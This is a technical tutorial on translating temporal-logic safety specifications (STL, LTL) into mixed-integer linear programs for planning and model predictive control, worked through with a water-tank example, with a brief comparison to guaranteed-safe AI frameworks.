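# Encoding temporal-logic safety specifications as mixed-integer constraints

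## What are temporal-logic rules and mixed-integer programs?

A temporal-logic specification is a rule about what a system must do over time, written in a formal language in which every sentence has an exact meaning. Two examples are "the tank never overflows" and "after a fault, the voltage returns to normal within ten minutes". When the rule covers a limited period, engineers can translate it into linear inequalities over ordinary numbers and yes-or-no variables, add the equations that describe the system, and pass everything to an optimisation solver. The solver then searches for a plan that obeys the rule and minimises a chosen objective. The method draws on formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify and verify systems, and on operations research, which uses the same solvers to plan production, transport and energy supply.

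Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into systems design in 1977, which Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, count as a turning point in verification. LTL suits programs and digital circuits, where a condition is either true or false. For quantities such as voltages and temperatures, *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced the variant now known as signal temporal logic (STL). Maler and Nickovic designed it for monitoring, which means checking whether an existing signal obeys a rule. Planning requires finding a signal that obeys the rule. For that purpose, *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) presented two automatic translations from STL into mixed-integer constraints. An earlier project on aircraft power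 loads had relied on translation by hand, which Raman and colleagues call cumbersome and specific to that problem.

### A tank with a pump

Most of the ideas fit into an example with a single changing number. Let x(t) be the water level in a tank at step t, in metres, and let u(t) be what a pump adds during that step (or removes, if u(t) is negative). The planning problem is this:

- the tank starts empty: x(0) = 0
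- the level changes only through the pump: x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)
- the pump has limited power: |u(t)| ≤ 1
- the level stays within the tank at all times: 0 ≤ x(t) ≤ 3
- the level is at least 2 at some step from 0 to 3
- among all plans that meet these conditions, choose one with the smallest total pumping, |u(0)| + |u(1)| + |u(2)|

This example can be solved by hand. Going from 0 to 2 metres takes at least 2 metres of pumping, and pumping 1, then 1, then 0 achieves that, so the minimum objective value is 2.

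A **trajectory** is the sequence of states and inputs over the steps considered, such as the states 0, 1, 2, 2 with the inputs 1, 1, 0. The second line of the list is the system's dynamics, which determine the whole trajectory once the starting state and the inputs are chosen. Larger systems have the same form. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, use x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where x and u are lists of numbers and A and B are fixed matrices. In the tank example, both matrices are just the number 1. Real tanks change continuously, so modelers usually pick a sampling time, say one minute, and describe the system only at those moments, which already makes the model differ somewhat from the real tank.

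A **predicate** is a basic true-or-false condition on the state at one time step, such as x(t) ≥ 2. Its general form is μ(x(t)) ≥ 0 for some function μ. In the example, μ(x) = x − 2. Translating the predicate into linear inequalities requires μ to be linear.

The **horizon** is the number of time steps that a plan or a rule covers. The tank plan has a horizon of 3, so it has three inputs and four states. For a rule, the horizon is how many steps ahead one must look to decide whether the rule holds. Raman and colleagues compute a sufficient horizon by adding the upper time limits of nested operators. For example, if every step from 0 to 10 must be followed by some event 1 to 6 steps later, then 10 + 6 = 16 steps are enough.

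### The grammar of signal temporal logic

STL builds long formulas out of short ones. Every predicate is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are

¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), φ ∨ ψ (or), G[a,b] φ (always), F[a,b] φ (eventually), φ U[a,b] ψ (until).

The letters G and F stand for "globally" and "in the future"; many papers draw a square and a diamond instead. The numbers in brackets count from the step t at which one evaluates the formula:

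- G[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at every step from t+a to t+b.
- F[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at one or more of those steps.
- φ U[a,b] ψ is true at t if ψ is true at some step from t+a to t+b, and φ is true at the steps before it.

The list could be shortened to negation, conjunction and until, because "eventually φ" means the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ".

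Definitions of "until" differ on when φ must hold. Raman and colleagues require φ from step t up to and including the step at which ψ becomes true. In the definition of Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, φ need not hold at that last step. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires φ only from the start of the time window. For example, if the rule is "the valve stays shut until the tank is full, which happens between steps 5 and 10" and the valve opens briefly at step 2, the trajectory breaks the rule under the first two definitions but may still satisfy it under the third. Anyone moving a formula between tools therefore needs to check which definition the new tool uses.

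The tank's rule needs only always and eventually:

φ = G[0,3] (x ≥ 0 ∧ x ≤ 3) ∧ F[0,3] (x ≥ 2).

Much of what the language can express comes from nesting temporal operators. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit testing in which the absolute value of a signal x is always below 6 and, whenever a trigger rises, |x| drops below 1 within 600 time units and stays there for at least 300. The second requirement becomes G(trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1), where "A → B" abbreviates "not A, or B". The order of the operators matters because F[0,600] G[0,300] requires the signal to settle, whereas G[0,300] F[0,600] would let it keep leaving the band as long as it returned within 600 time units.

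### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict treats a tank that peaks at 1.99 metres like one that stays empty. STL therefore has a second semantics that yields a number, the **robustness** ρ, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. Donzé and Maler are the usual reference for STL; Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, had developed the idea earlier for metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits. The calculation follows the grammar:

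- for a predicate μ(x) ≥ 0, the robustness at step t is μ(x(t))
- "not" changes the sign
- "and" takes the minimum of the two values, "or" the maximum
- "always" takes the minimum over the steps in its window, "eventually" the maximum
- "until" takes, for each step t′ in the window, the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's lowest robustness up to t′, and then the maximum of these over all t′

"Always" is thus a long "and" along the time axis, and "eventually" a long "or". For the tank, the robustness of the whole rule is

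ρ = min( min over t of min(x(t), 3 − x(t)), max over t of (x(t) − 2) ).

Consider one plan that pumps 1, 1 and 0.5, and another that pumps 1 and then stops.

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, level x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | minimum: 0 |
| x − 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | maximum: 0.5 |
| Second plan, level x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
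| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | minimum: 0 |
| x − 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | maximum: −1 |

The second plan violates the rule because its highest level is one metre too low, so its robustness is min(0, −1) = −1. The first plan obeys the rule, but its robustness is min(0, 0.5) = 0 because the tank starts empty, exactly at the lower limit. Robustness reflects only the tightest point in the trajectory, so no plan can score above 0 on this formula.

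If the "always" part begins at step 1, the first plan scores 0.5, and no plan can score higher, because a peak of 2 + r metres leaves only 1 − r metres below the rim. The plan that pumps the least, with levels 0, 1, 2, 2, still scores 0. Gaining half a metre of margin requires pumping an extra half metre of water, and users must decide whether that is worthwhile. They can then set a minimum robustness, or include robustness in the objective along with the amount pumped.

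Whether a score of exactly 0 counts as satisfaction is a matter of convention. Kurtz and Lin count it, which works because their predicates include the boundary and their formulas contain no negation. Raman and colleagues use strict predicates such as x − 2 > 0, for which a score of 0 does not show whether the formula holds. Robustness also has units, so if a rule mixes metres with degrees, the minimum compares the two directly and the score means little until someone rescales the predicates. The score measures distance only in the signal's values. A separate measure, temporal robustness, gives how much earlier or later a trajectory can shift and still satisfy the rule.

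### Linear temporal logic

LTL has the same "not", "and" and "until" as STL, plus "next", which refers to the following step. It differs from STL in that its basic statements are plain propositions like "the robot is in the kitchen", with no underlying numerical value, and its temporal operators have no time bounds. F φ means that φ becomes true at some point, with no deadline, so LTL formulas describe infinite sequences of states.

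Tumova and colleagues list the patterns that roboticists use most. G F φ means that φ keeps coming true forever, as when a robot patrols a room. F G φ means that from some moment on φ stays true, which expresses convergence. G(φ → F ψ) means that a response follows every request. No finite record can confirm or refute any of the three. For example, a robot that must keep visiting the kitchen may stop after a hundred visits or return after a year away. A single bad step refutes a plain safety rule such as G φ, but no finite record confirms it. By contrast, a record through step 3 is enough to confirm or refute the tank's rule.

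Raman and colleagues remark that STL over sampled signals is formally equivalent to LTL, once time is counted in steps and each predicate is replaced with a true-or-false variable. In LTL, "eventually within 3 steps" becomes "now, or next, or next-next, or next-next-next". They keep STL partly for convenience. An engineer can write "within ten minutes" and not have to change it when the sampling time drops from five minutes to one, whereas the LTL version would have to grow from two steps to ten. They also keep it because optimising robustness has no natural counterpart in LTL, since replacing predicates with true-or-false propositions discards the distances that robustness measures.

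### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A **linear program** is the problem of finding numbers x₁, …, xₙ that minimise a weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ while satisfying a set of linear inequalities. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, and solvers routinely handle programs with very many variables.

However, linear inequalities cannot express the tank's "eventually" rule. Whenever two points satisfy a set of linear inequalities, the point halfway between them does too. The trajectory with levels 0, 1, 2, 1 reaches 2 metres at step 2, and the one with levels 0, 0, 1, 2 reaches it at step 3. Their average, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, never reaches 2 metres. Because the rule allows the tank to reach 2 metres at different steps, a trajectory halfway between two acceptable ones may break it.

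A **mixed-integer linear program** (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The most useful are **binary variables**, which can only be 0 or 1 and can therefore represent choices. For example, a binary variable can record whether the level has to be at least 2 at step 3. Allowing these choices makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every MILP in polynomial time. With n binary variables, a solver may have 2ⁿ combinations to consider, which is about a trillion when n is 40.

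Solvers avoid checking most of these combinations with the help of the **linear relaxation**, an easier problem in which the binary variables may take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation allows every solution the original problem allows, so its minimum objective value is a lower bound on the original's, and solvers can compute it quickly.

**Branch-and-bound** turns such bounds into a search. Suppose a building needs at least 5 kilowatts of heat from three heaters, each of which is either on or off. Heater A gives 2 kilowatts and costs 4, heater B gives 3 and costs 3, heater C gives 4 and costs 7. The relaxation switches B fully on and C half on, for a cost of 6.5. Half a heater is no use to anyone, but now it is certain that no plan costs less than 6.5. The solver branches on the fractional variable:

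- With C off, only A and B together reach 5 kilowatts. They cost 7, and both are fully on, so this is a real plan and the best so far. The field calls it the incumbent.
- With C on, the relaxation adds a third of B and arrives at a cost of 8.

Every plan with C on therefore costs at least 8, and the solver has already found a plan that costs 7. It discards the whole branch, which contains four on-off combinations, without examining any of them. (The best actual plan in that branch costs 10.) No other branches remain, so the plan that costs 7 is optimal.

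In larger problems the solver keeps splitting. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, list three ways a branch can end: its relaxation has no solution, its bound is no better than the incumbent, or its relaxed optimum has whole numbers wherever they are required. The order in which the solver picks variables and branches affects only the speed. Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* that all modern exact MILP solvers are built around this search, including the commercial programs CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress and the academic SCIP. They add preprocessing, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and quick heuristics for finding a first incumbent.

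A search that is stopped early can still give a useful result. If the heater search had stopped after the first branch, it would have returned a plan of cost 7 and a guarantee that no plan costs less than 6.5. In the worst case, though, the bounds rule out almost nothing and the search has to try nearly every possibility.

### Sound and complete

A planning method is **sound** if every plan it returns obeys the rule, and **complete** if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Kurtz and Lin claim soundness, completeness and global optimality for mixed-integer encodings of STL. Many faster methods give up completeness. For instance, gradient-based optimisers can replace the non-smooth minima and maxima of robustness with smooth approximations and follow the gradient, but they may settle in a local optimum and miss a plan that exists.

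Completeness is useful when no plan exists. Suppose the tank had to reach 2 metres by step 1, but the pump could add only 1 metre. A complete method would report that no plan exists, and the engineer could then buy a stronger pump or relax the deadline. When an incomplete method fails, the engineer learns little, because a better starting guess might have worked.

Synthesis from STL rules is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, every method that is both sound and complete takes exponential time on some inputs. Another method might run faster on typical problems, but it would still have that worst case. Soundness and completeness also assume exact arithmetic, while nearly all MILP solvers round numbers and allow small tolerances. Most importantly, both guarantees apply to the model. A sound method returns plans that keep x(t) within its limits if the tank follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), but a leaking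 tank does not follow that equation.

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI), a family of approaches to AI safety, also depends explicitly on a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, ideally an auditable proof certificate, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the tank example, these correspond roughly to the dynamics, the STL formula and the solver. The solver is the loosest match, because a MILP solver constructs one plan for one starting state, while the verifier has to certify an AI system that somebody else may have built. Operations research has long had its own models, constraints and solvers, which raises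 the question of what GS AI adds, and whether a richer specification language is part of it.

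## How is a signal temporal logic rule turned into constraints?

The standard translation, which Raman and colleagues first presented at a conference in 2014, follows the grammar of STL. It gives every part of a formula a variable at every step where that part's truth matters. Inequalities then force each variable to agree with the variables of the smaller parts it depends on. A final constraint sets the variable for the whole rule to 1 at step 0, so every solution is a trajectory that obeys the rule.

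### Unrolling the formula

**Unrolling** a formula means writing out each "always" as an "and" and each "eventually" as an "or", with one part per step. The tank's rule becomes

(0 ≤ x(0) ≤ 3) and … and (0 ≤ x(3) ≤ 3) and (x(0) ≥ 2 or x(1) ≥ 2 or x(2) ≥ 2 or x(3) ≥ 2).

Each predicate μ now gets a binary variable z(t) at each step, which should be 1 if the predicate holds and 0 if it does not. Two inequalities tie it to the state:

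- μ(x(t)) ≤ M·z(t) − ε
- −μ(x(t)) ≤ M·(1 − z(t)) − ε

Here ε is a small positive number and M is a constant at least ε larger than any value that μ or −μ can take. If z(t) = 1, the lower inequality requires μ(x(t)) ≥ ε, so the predicate holds, while the upper one only requires μ(x(t)) ≤ M − ε, which is always true. If z(t) = 0, the upper inequality requires μ(x(t)) ≤ −ε, and the lower one is always true. An inequality that a large constant can make always true in this way is called a **big-M constraint**. The size of M affects how fast the program can be solved, but in exact arithmetic any sufficiently large value is correct.

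The ε is there because linear programs cannot contain strict inequalities, but it also prevents μ(x(t)) from lying strictly between −ε and ε. The tank starts at exactly 0 metres, so the predicate x ≥ 0 has the value 0 at the first step. Neither z(0) = 0 nor z(0) = 1 then satisfies both inequalities, and the solver would report that no plan exists. *Non-uniform Sampled Motion Planning for Continuous-time STL* (2020) gives the same two inequalities without ε. A predicate whose value is exactly 0 may then count as either true or false, which rarely matters in practice. The tank examples below use this version.

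The remaining constraints connect each formula's variable z to the variables of its parts:

| Formula | Constraints |
|---|---|
| not φ | z = 1 − z(φ) |
| φ₁ and … and φₘ | z ≤ z(φᵢ) for every i, and z ≥ 1 − m + z(φ₁) + … + z(φₘ) |
| φ₁ or … or φₘ | z ≥ z(φᵢ) for every i, and z ≤ z(φ₁) + … + z(φₘ) |
| always φ, from a to b | the "and" constraints, applied to φ at steps t+a to t+b |
| eventually φ, from a to b | the "or" constraints, applied to φ at steps t+a to t+b |

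If all three parts of a three-part "and" are 1, its variable must be at least 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. If any part is 0, the variable can be at most 0. The constraints rule out values between 0 and 1, so Raman and colleagues declare only the predicate variables as binary and let all the others be continuous.

Raman and colleagues split the "until" formula φ U[a,b] ψ into three conditions: φ holds from now to step a, ψ holds at some step from a to b, and from step a onwards φ holds until ψ does, with no deadline. They compute the third condition backwards from the end of the horizon. At the last step, it is true if ψ is true. At any earlier step, it is true if ψ is true, or if φ is true and the condition holds at the next step. Because each step reuses the result for the next one, the translation does not have to list every step at which ψ might become true.

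The recursion does not quite match their formal definition, which requires φ to still hold at the step when ψ becomes true. For example, if a valve must stay shut until the tank is full, and it opens at the same step the tank becomes full, the trajectory satisfies the recursion but violates the definition.

### Rules without negation

With the constraints in the table, a variable is 1 exactly when its formula holds. Half of them become unnecessary once the formula contains no "not". Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, show that every STL formula has such a negation-free form, which they call positive normal form. To find it, one pushes each "not" inwards until it reaches a predicate:

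- "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "(not φ) or (not ψ)", and the other way round for "or"
- "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ", and "not eventually φ" becomes "always not φ"
- a negated "until" becomes a related operator called "release", which consists of "always", "or" and "until"
- a negated predicate changes sign, so "not (x ≥ 2)" becomes 2 − x ≥ 0

Changing the sign puts the boundary x = 2 on both sides, which is acceptable if a robustness of 0 counts as satisfaction. A predicate that appears both with and without a "not" becomes two predicates, so the number of predicates doubles in the worst case.

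In a negation-free formula, making one part true can never make the whole formula false. It is therefore enough that z = 1 guarantees that the formula holds; if z = 0, the formula may be true or false. This leaves the constraints μ(x(t)) ≥ −M·(1 − z) for predicates, z ≤ z(φᵢ) for each part of an "and", and z ≤ z(φ₁) + … + z(φₘ) for "or". Dropping the other constraints excludes no trajectory that obeys the rule, because setting every variable to its formula's actual truth value satisfies the remaining constraints. It also admits no trajectory that breaks the rule, provided the alternatives of each "or" have binary variables. If the whole rule has the value 1, so does every part of an "and" and at least one part of an "or", and this continues down to predicates that hold.

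An "and" needs no binary variable of its own because its parts can share one. For instance, "(A and B) or (C and D)" needs one binary variable to switch on both A and B, and another to switch on both C and D. If an "and" is not inside any "or", its predicates become linear constraints. Raman and colleagues prove that rules built only from predicates, negated predicates, "and" and "always" keep a convex problem convex. If the dynamics and the objective are linear, the problem is then a linear program.

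Many safety rules fall outside this easy class. Saha and Julius (2016), in *An MILP Approach for Real-time Optimal Controller Synthesis with Metric Temporal Logic*, consider regions with flat sides. A robot is inside such a region when it satisfies one linear inequality for every side, and outside when it violates at least one of them. Because staying outside is an "or" condition, it requires a binary variable for each side at each time step. Avoiding one rectangular table for 26 time steps therefore takes 4 × 26 = 104 binary variables.

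### The tank as a complete program

The tank's rule contains no "not". Its "always" part turns into plain limits on the level, and only the "eventually" part needs binary variables. The objective contains absolute values, which are not linear, but Saha and Julius use a standard remedy: an extra variable v(t) with −v(t) ≤ u(t) ≤ v(t), which minimisation pushes down to |u(t)|. The level is never negative, so M = 2 is large enough. The complete program is to minimise v(0) + v(1) + v(2) subject to

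- x(0) = 0
- x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) for t = 0, 1, 2
- −1 ≤ u(t) ≤ 1 and −v(t) ≤ u(t) ≤ v(t) for t = 0, 1, 2
- 0 ≤ x(t) ≤ 3 for t = 0, 1, 2, 3
- x(t) ≥ 2 − 2·(1 − z(t)) for t = 0, 1, 2, 3
- z(0) + z(1) + z(2) + z(3) ≥ 1
- z(t) is 0 or 1 for t = 0, 1, 2, 3

Setting z(t) = 1 requires the level to be at least 2 metres at step t. With z(t) = 0, the inequality becomes x(t) ≥ 0, which other constraints already require. The pump is too weak to reach 2 metres by step 1, so z(0) and z(1) must be 0, and only z(2) and z(3) can be 1. The pumping plans 1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 1; and 0, 1, 1 are all optimal. In the first plan, the level is still 2 metres at step 3, but the solver may set z(2) = 1 and leave z(3) at 0, since only one z(t) has to be 1.

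Here the rule takes 4 binary variables and 13 inequalities. Applying the full table of constraints mechanically to the same rule would produce 12 binary variables, 7 continuous truth variables and 49 inequalities.

### Counting the binary variables

The count also depends on whether the translation reuses variables. Consider the rule that at every step from 0 to 20 the tank must reach 2 metres within the next 5 steps, which is G[0,20] F[0,5] (x ≥ 2). It concerns the levels at steps 0 to 25, so 26 binary variables are enough, together with 21 inequalities of the form

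z(t) + z(t+1) + … + z(t+5) ≥ 1.

The windows overlap, so they can share binary variables. For example, z(5) appears in six of the inequalities. If the software created new variables for every window, it would need 21 × 6 = 126. In general, the rule "always, over steps 0 to N, eventually within k steps" needs N + k + 1 binary variables if the windows share them and (N + 1)(k + 1) if they don't. For N = 100 and k = 50, that is 151 variables with sharing and 5,151 without.

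The encoding of Raman and colleagues reuses the same binary variables wherever a predicate repeats in the formula. The number of binary variables grows with the horizon times the number of distinct predicates, regardless of how many operators the formula has, because operators add only continuous variables.

### Robustness in place of truth values

Raman and colleagues also give an encoding in which each formula has a variable r for its robustness. For a predicate, r equals μ(x(t)), which needs no binary variable. "And" and "always" require a minimum. To make r the smallest of r₁, …, rₘ, the encoding introduces a binary selector pᵢ for each of them:

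- p₁ + … + pₘ = 1
- r ≤ rᵢ for every i
- rᵢ − M·(1 − pᵢ) ≤ r ≤ rᵢ + M·(1 − pᵢ) for every i

Exactly one selector is 1, and r must equal the value it selects. Because r also cannot exceed any of the other values, the selected value is the smallest. For a maximum, the middle line becomes r ≥ rᵢ. With the tank levels 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, the selector for step 3 is 1 because x − 2 is largest there.

This requires more binary variables. The highest level in one window may lie outside the next, so each window needs its own selectors. The rule with 21 windows needs 126 selectors, plus 21 for the outer minimum. Raman and colleagues estimate that the number of binary variables is proportional to the horizon times the number of operators, but their estimate does not include the length of the windows.

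Raman and colleagues also timed both encodings on four formulas, using the solver Gurobi and a horizon of 30 steps. The robustness encoding produced between 2.3 and 5.3 times as many constraints as the Boolean encoding. On three formulas, the solver took less than 0.15 seconds with either encoding. On the fourth, an "eventually" with two more inside it, it took 0.2 seconds with the Boolean encoding and 239 seconds with the robustness encoding. They could not explain this difference. The experiment shows that the gap can be very large, but it provides little evidence of how large the gap usually is, because the test system had no dynamics.

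For negation-free rules, we can maximise robustness with fewer binary variables by replacing every predicate μ(x(t)) ≥ 0 with μ(x(t)) ≥ δ, where δ is one additional continuous variable, and maximising δ. Subtracting δ from every predicate lowers all the minima and maxima by δ, so the modified rule holds exactly when the original has a robustness of at least δ. The rule with 21 windows then needs 26 binary variables again. For the tank, with the "always" part starting at step 1, the constraints become δ ≤ x(t) ≤ 3 − δ and x(t) ≥ 2 + δ − M·(1 − z(t)), and the largest possible δ is half a metre, the margin found earlier by hand. Saha and Julius use the same idea with a fixed δ, shrinking the regions the robot should be in and enlarging the ones it should avoid.

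### What keeps the program linear

The result is a MILP if the dynamics are linear or piecewise linear, the predicates and the objective are linear, time is discrete, and every temporal operator has an upper time limit. A convex quadratic objective, such as the squared effort of a motor, makes it a mixed-integer quadratic program, which the main solvers also accept. Problems that violate the other conditions are harder to handle.

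A wheeled robot with heading θ and speed v moves forward by v·cos(θ), which is not linear. *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) uses linear motion in its experiments and notes that the wheeled model would need a piecewise-linear approximation or another type of solver. The approximation adds binary variables, and the resulting plans obey the rule only under the approximate model. A change of coordinates sometimes makes the dynamics linear, and Saha and Julius allow this if the rule can be stated in the new coordinates.

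Some predicates are nonlinear. For example, "within 5 metres of the charger" describes a disc, which the modeler has to replace with a polygon. A polygon inside the disc is safe but excludes some acceptable positions, while one that extends outside the disc admits some unacceptable ones.

A discrete-time encoding does not check what happens between samples. Sadraddini and Belta warn that a formula may hold for the sampled system and fail for the continuous one, and *Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Control Barrier Function* (2019) makes the same point about the "always" operator. For example, if a robot moves one metre between samples, a plan can take it through a table half a metre wide without any sampled position touching the table.

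When an operator's time window runs past the end of the plan, the encoding needs a convention for the missing steps. Paul and colleagues count an "eventually" with such a window as false. They define "always φ" as "not eventually not φ", so an "always" with such a window counts as true, even if the trajectory has already violated it. With a plan of 10 steps, the rule "the level stays below 3 metres from step 0 to step 12" would count as satisfied even if the tank overflowed at step 4. The plan therefore has to be at least as long as the rule's horizon, and an operator without an upper time limit has no finite horizon.

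### Where the method comes from

The method for modelling the system comes from control theory. *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints* (Bemporad and Morari, 1999) introduced **mixed logical dynamical systems**, which consist of linear dynamic equations and linear inequalities over real and integer variables. Suppose the tank has an overflow valve that opens at 2.5 metres and drains half a metre per step. A binary variable w(t), tied to the predicate x(t) ≥ 2.5 by a big-M pair, is 1 when the valve is open and 0 otherwise, and the dynamics become x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − 0.5·w(t). The system's logic and the rule's logic therefore take the same form and fit into one program. The framework also covers finite state machines and nonlinear systems that piecewise-linear functions can approximate. Bemporad and Morari's controller could already follow logical rules, but those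 rules had no temporal operators.

Unrolling comes from bounded model checking, a technique for finding bugs in digital circuits and programs. The engineer fixes a number of steps, writes "there is an execution of this length that breaks the specification" as a Boolean formula, and passes it to a solver. To find a plan instead of a bug, the engineer asks for an execution that satisfies the specification. In 2008, *Optimal Control of Mixed Logical Dynamical Systems with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* combined bounded model checking with optimal control by translating LTL rules into mixed-integer linear constraints. Raman and colleagues claim to be the first to have used bounded model checking for synthesis from full STL. Earlier work had covered LTL and a timed logic without nested operators.

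### Solving the program again at every step

A plan made at step 0 does not account for later unexpected events, such as a leak. In **model predictive control** (MPC), the controller solves the program, applies only the first input, measures the new state and solves again.

The measured state alone is not enough to enforce a temporal rule. Suppose the solver picks the plan that pumps 0, 1, 1, which is as good as any other, and the controller applies the 0. If the controller then restarts the rule from step 1, it again has an empty tank and three steps to fill it, so it may wait again. The tank could stay empty forever even though every plan obeys the rule. If the controller instead keeps the original deadline of step 3, it has to pump at full power in both remaining steps.

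Raman and colleagues keep the past states and inputs in the program as fixed numbers. This is enough for a rule with a single deadline. For a rule of the form "always φ", where φ looks H steps ahead, a new copy of φ starts at every step, and the copies from the last H steps may still be undecided. If the tank has to be back at 2 metres within 3 steps of any drop below 1 metre, a drop at step 7 creates a deadline at step 10 that the controller must still account for at step 9. The program therefore spans 2H steps, and once the controller has run for long enough, H of them are in the past. Raman and colleagues prove that if the solver finds a plan at every step, the system obeys "always φ" forever. The proof assumes exact forecasts of outside disturbances, and it does not show that a plan will always exist.

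Sadraddini and Belta's controller also stores history, but it can revise every input it has not yet applied. They say the algorithm of Raman and colleagues keeps some inputs it computed earlier and may therefore miss a way to recover after a disturbance. Their own controller plans for all disturbances within a known range. If it finds no plan, it relaxes the predicates as little as possible. For the tank, x(t) ≥ 2 would become x(t) + ζ ≥ 2, with a penalty on ζ in the objective.

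### Sequences of tasks in recent encodings

In 2026, researchers were still using the same method for languages that describe sequences of tasks more directly than STL. In *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Smith, Ahmad and Leahy (2026) use a logic whose main operators are "hold", "within" and "concatenation". In their example, a robot must stay in region A for 4 steps within a window of 8, then in B for 4 steps within 10, then in C for 3 steps within 11, and avoid an obstacle throughout.

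"Hold" works like "always", and "within" works like "eventually". "Within" needs one binary variable for each possible starting step, and concatenation needs two per step to encode when one task ends and the next begins. "Hold" and "and" need none because the program maximises robustness, which pushes r up to the smallest rᵢ under the constraints r ≤ rᵢ. This fails if a negation applies to the "and" as a whole. Smith and colleagues also negate whole formulas by changing the sign of r. Maximisation would then push the inner r down without limit, and the program would report a robustness that the trajectory does not have. Converting the rule to negation-free form first avoids this problem.

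When Smith and colleagues translated their specifications into STL and solved both versions, STL was slightly faster on average for short task sequences and slower for those with four or more tasks. For MPC, they replace the stored history with an automaton, a small state machine that records which tasks the robot has completed. The controller then plans only to the end of the current task, so in the example it looks at most 11 steps ahead instead of 50. They estimate that this needs at most 30 binary variables, against about 150 with the full horizon. Both figures assume that avoiding the obstacle adds no binary variables, although the obstacle is a square and would add four per step in Saha and Julius's formulation. Planning one task at a time can also leave the robot somewhere from which it cannot reach the next region in time. Their guarantee covers only runs in which the solver finds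 a plan with positive robustness at every step.

Robotics engineers often describe missions as behaviour trees, diagrams of tasks in which each node reports success, failure or "still running". In *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis*, Matheu, Baras and Belta (2026) represent these reports as +1, −1 and 0. Each predicate at each step has three binary variables, exactly one of which is 1. "And" is again a minimum and "or" a maximum. An "always" that runs past the end of the plan is false if the trajectory has already violated it and otherwise at most unknown, which avoids the problem with the overflowing tank.

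Matheu and colleagues' "sequence" operator is true if the trajectory can be cut in two so that the earlier part completes one task and the later part completes the next. Every truth value depends on where a piece of the trajectory starts and ends. For a sequence of k tasks over N steps, the number of constraints grows like N to the power k + 1, whereas for STL it grows in proportion to N, but the user does not have to fix the time at which one task ends and the next begins. For simple tasks, STL can also leave this time open by nesting, as in "eventually reach A, and from there eventually reach B", although the STL formula that Matheu and colleagues use for comparison fixes it.

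Gurobi took 97 seconds to find an optimal plan for one robot over 25 steps, with 4,800 integer variables. A program for three robots over 20 steps had only 2,040 integer variables and took 308 seconds.

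## How can a finite program handle a rule that must hold forever?

Unrolling needs an upper time limit on every operator, but LTL's G ("always") and F ("eventually") have none. For example, the rule that a robot must visit A again and again forever is written G F A. Written out, this is an infinitely long "and" whose parts are each an infinitely long "or". Cutting the formula off at step 100 changes its meaning, because a robot that visits A at step 100 and then breaks down would satisfy the shortened rule.

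The usual solution keeps the rule unchanged and searches only for infinite trajectories that have a finite description. A **lasso** is such a trajectory, with a finite start followed by a loop that repeats forever. Suppose a robot's dynamics do not change over time, and it is in the same state at step 5 as at step 1. It can then repeat the inputs from steps 1 to 4 forever and pass through the same states each time, so the six states at steps 0 to 5 determine the whole infinite trajectory.

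Lassos come from bounded model checking, where a bug may be an infinite execution, such as a program that never answers a request. In *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (2006), Biere, Heljanko and colleagues translated LTL into Boolean formulas whose size grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In *Optimization-based Trajectory Generation with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014), Wolff, Topcu and Murray used mixed-integer constraints to connect this translation to continuous states.

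### Closing the loop

For a plan with steps 0 to k, the encoding adds binary variables ℓ(1), …, ℓ(k). Setting ℓ(j) = 1 means that step j comes after step k. The constraints are

- ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(k) = 1
- x(k) ≤ x(j−1) + M·(1 − ℓ(j)) for j = 1, …, k
- x(k) ≥ x(j−1) − M·(1 − ℓ(j)) for j = 1, …, k

Exactly one ℓ(j) is 1, and for that j the two inequalities force x(k) = x(j−1). The system is then back where it was just before step j, so it can repeat steps j to k. For every other j, the inequalities are always true if M is at least the largest possible difference between two states. A state with several components needs a pair of inequalities for each component. All these constraints are linear, so the problem remains a mixed-integer linear program when the lasso is added.

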